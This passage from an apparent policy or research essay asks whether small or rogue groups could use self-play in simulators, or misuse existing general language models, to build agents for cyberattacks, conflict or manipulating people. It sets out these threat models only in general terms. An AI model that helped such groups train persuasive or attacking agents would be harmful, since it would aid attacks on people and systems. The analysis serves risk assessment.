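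*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites growing evidence that language models are poor substitutes for human users. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) uses language models in place of people to train a persuasive agent, but warns that the models can be biased, drift in their behaviour and be sensitive to how instructions are worded. An agent that practises only on such models may mainly learn to persuade language models.

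Developers can copy a stock exchange's rules exactly and test a trading agent on years of recorded prices, but those prices don't move when the agent buys. A realistic simulator needs traders that respond to the agent's trades, and these are hard to model because real traders keep their strategies secret.

Replaying recorded games was enough to check the Generals.io simulator, but nobody can test a simulated war that way, because each war happens once and much of what the commanders knew may never become public. A small group could therefore train an excellent player of its own war game without learning whether the game resembles a real war.

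### Whether learned simulators will remove the obstacle

Some researchers expect simulators to improve quickly. Developers can train a neural network to predict what happens next, instead of programming every rule, and let the agent practise inside those predictions. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) does this for network defence. Its agent learns mostly from these predictions and uses a slower network of virtual machines only to collect data. This could make training much faster.

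Cusumano-Towner and colleagues think combining self-play with realistic simulated camera images will probably become feasible in the coming years. They also suggest using self-play for other agents that work closely with people, in physical and digital settings. Language models can write simulators too, as GPT-5 did for GameSmith's games. GameSmith's checks could catch programming errors, but could not show whether a set of rules describes a real conflict.

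A learned simulator is reliable only in situations similar to those in its data. Self-play favors any strategy that wins, including those that exploit the simulator's wrong predictions, as the box-riding seekers exploited wrong physics. Developers can correct these predictions by trying the agent's new strategies in the real system and adding the results to the data, which they can do repeatedly on a network they own. A rogue group would have to try its strategies on its actual opponent, which would be slow and might expose the group.

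An agent may need only a little real data. Cornelisse and colleagues found that thirty minutes of human driving data made a clear difference. But they already had an accurate simulator of how cars move, and real maps and starting positions from a large collection of recorded traffic, so the human data only had to correct the driving style.

### Misusing a model that already exists

A small group that wants to cause harm can more easily misuse a general language model that someone else has trained than train its own strategic agent. It does not need a simulator to do so, and the model has already learned from human text how people write and negotiate, whereas a Stratego agent can only play Stratego.

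Fogelson and colleagues discuss dangerous capabilities mainly in terms of general models, such as one that reliably helps a user reproduce a software vulnerability. As with phishing, the model only has to be good enough, so a group would gain little from making it superhuman. Limits on training compute cannot prevent this kind of misuse, because the group might not train a model at all.

The case for worrying about self-play is stronger where opponents adapt. Fogelson and colleagues say that the speed of an attack and the ability to adapt to active defenders may have no natural limit. A public model that both attackers and defenders can use gives neither side a clear advantage, but one side might gain an advantage from extra training for a particular contest.

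A group could also combine the two approaches by starting with a general language model and improving it through self-play. This is plausible because human data helped self-play agents work with people in Diplomacy and driving, and a language model has learned from far more human data than those agents did. So far, self-play with language models has brought modest gains on reasoning tests and has not produced strong strategists. To get better at manipulating people, such a model would also need to practise on realistic simulated people or many real ones.
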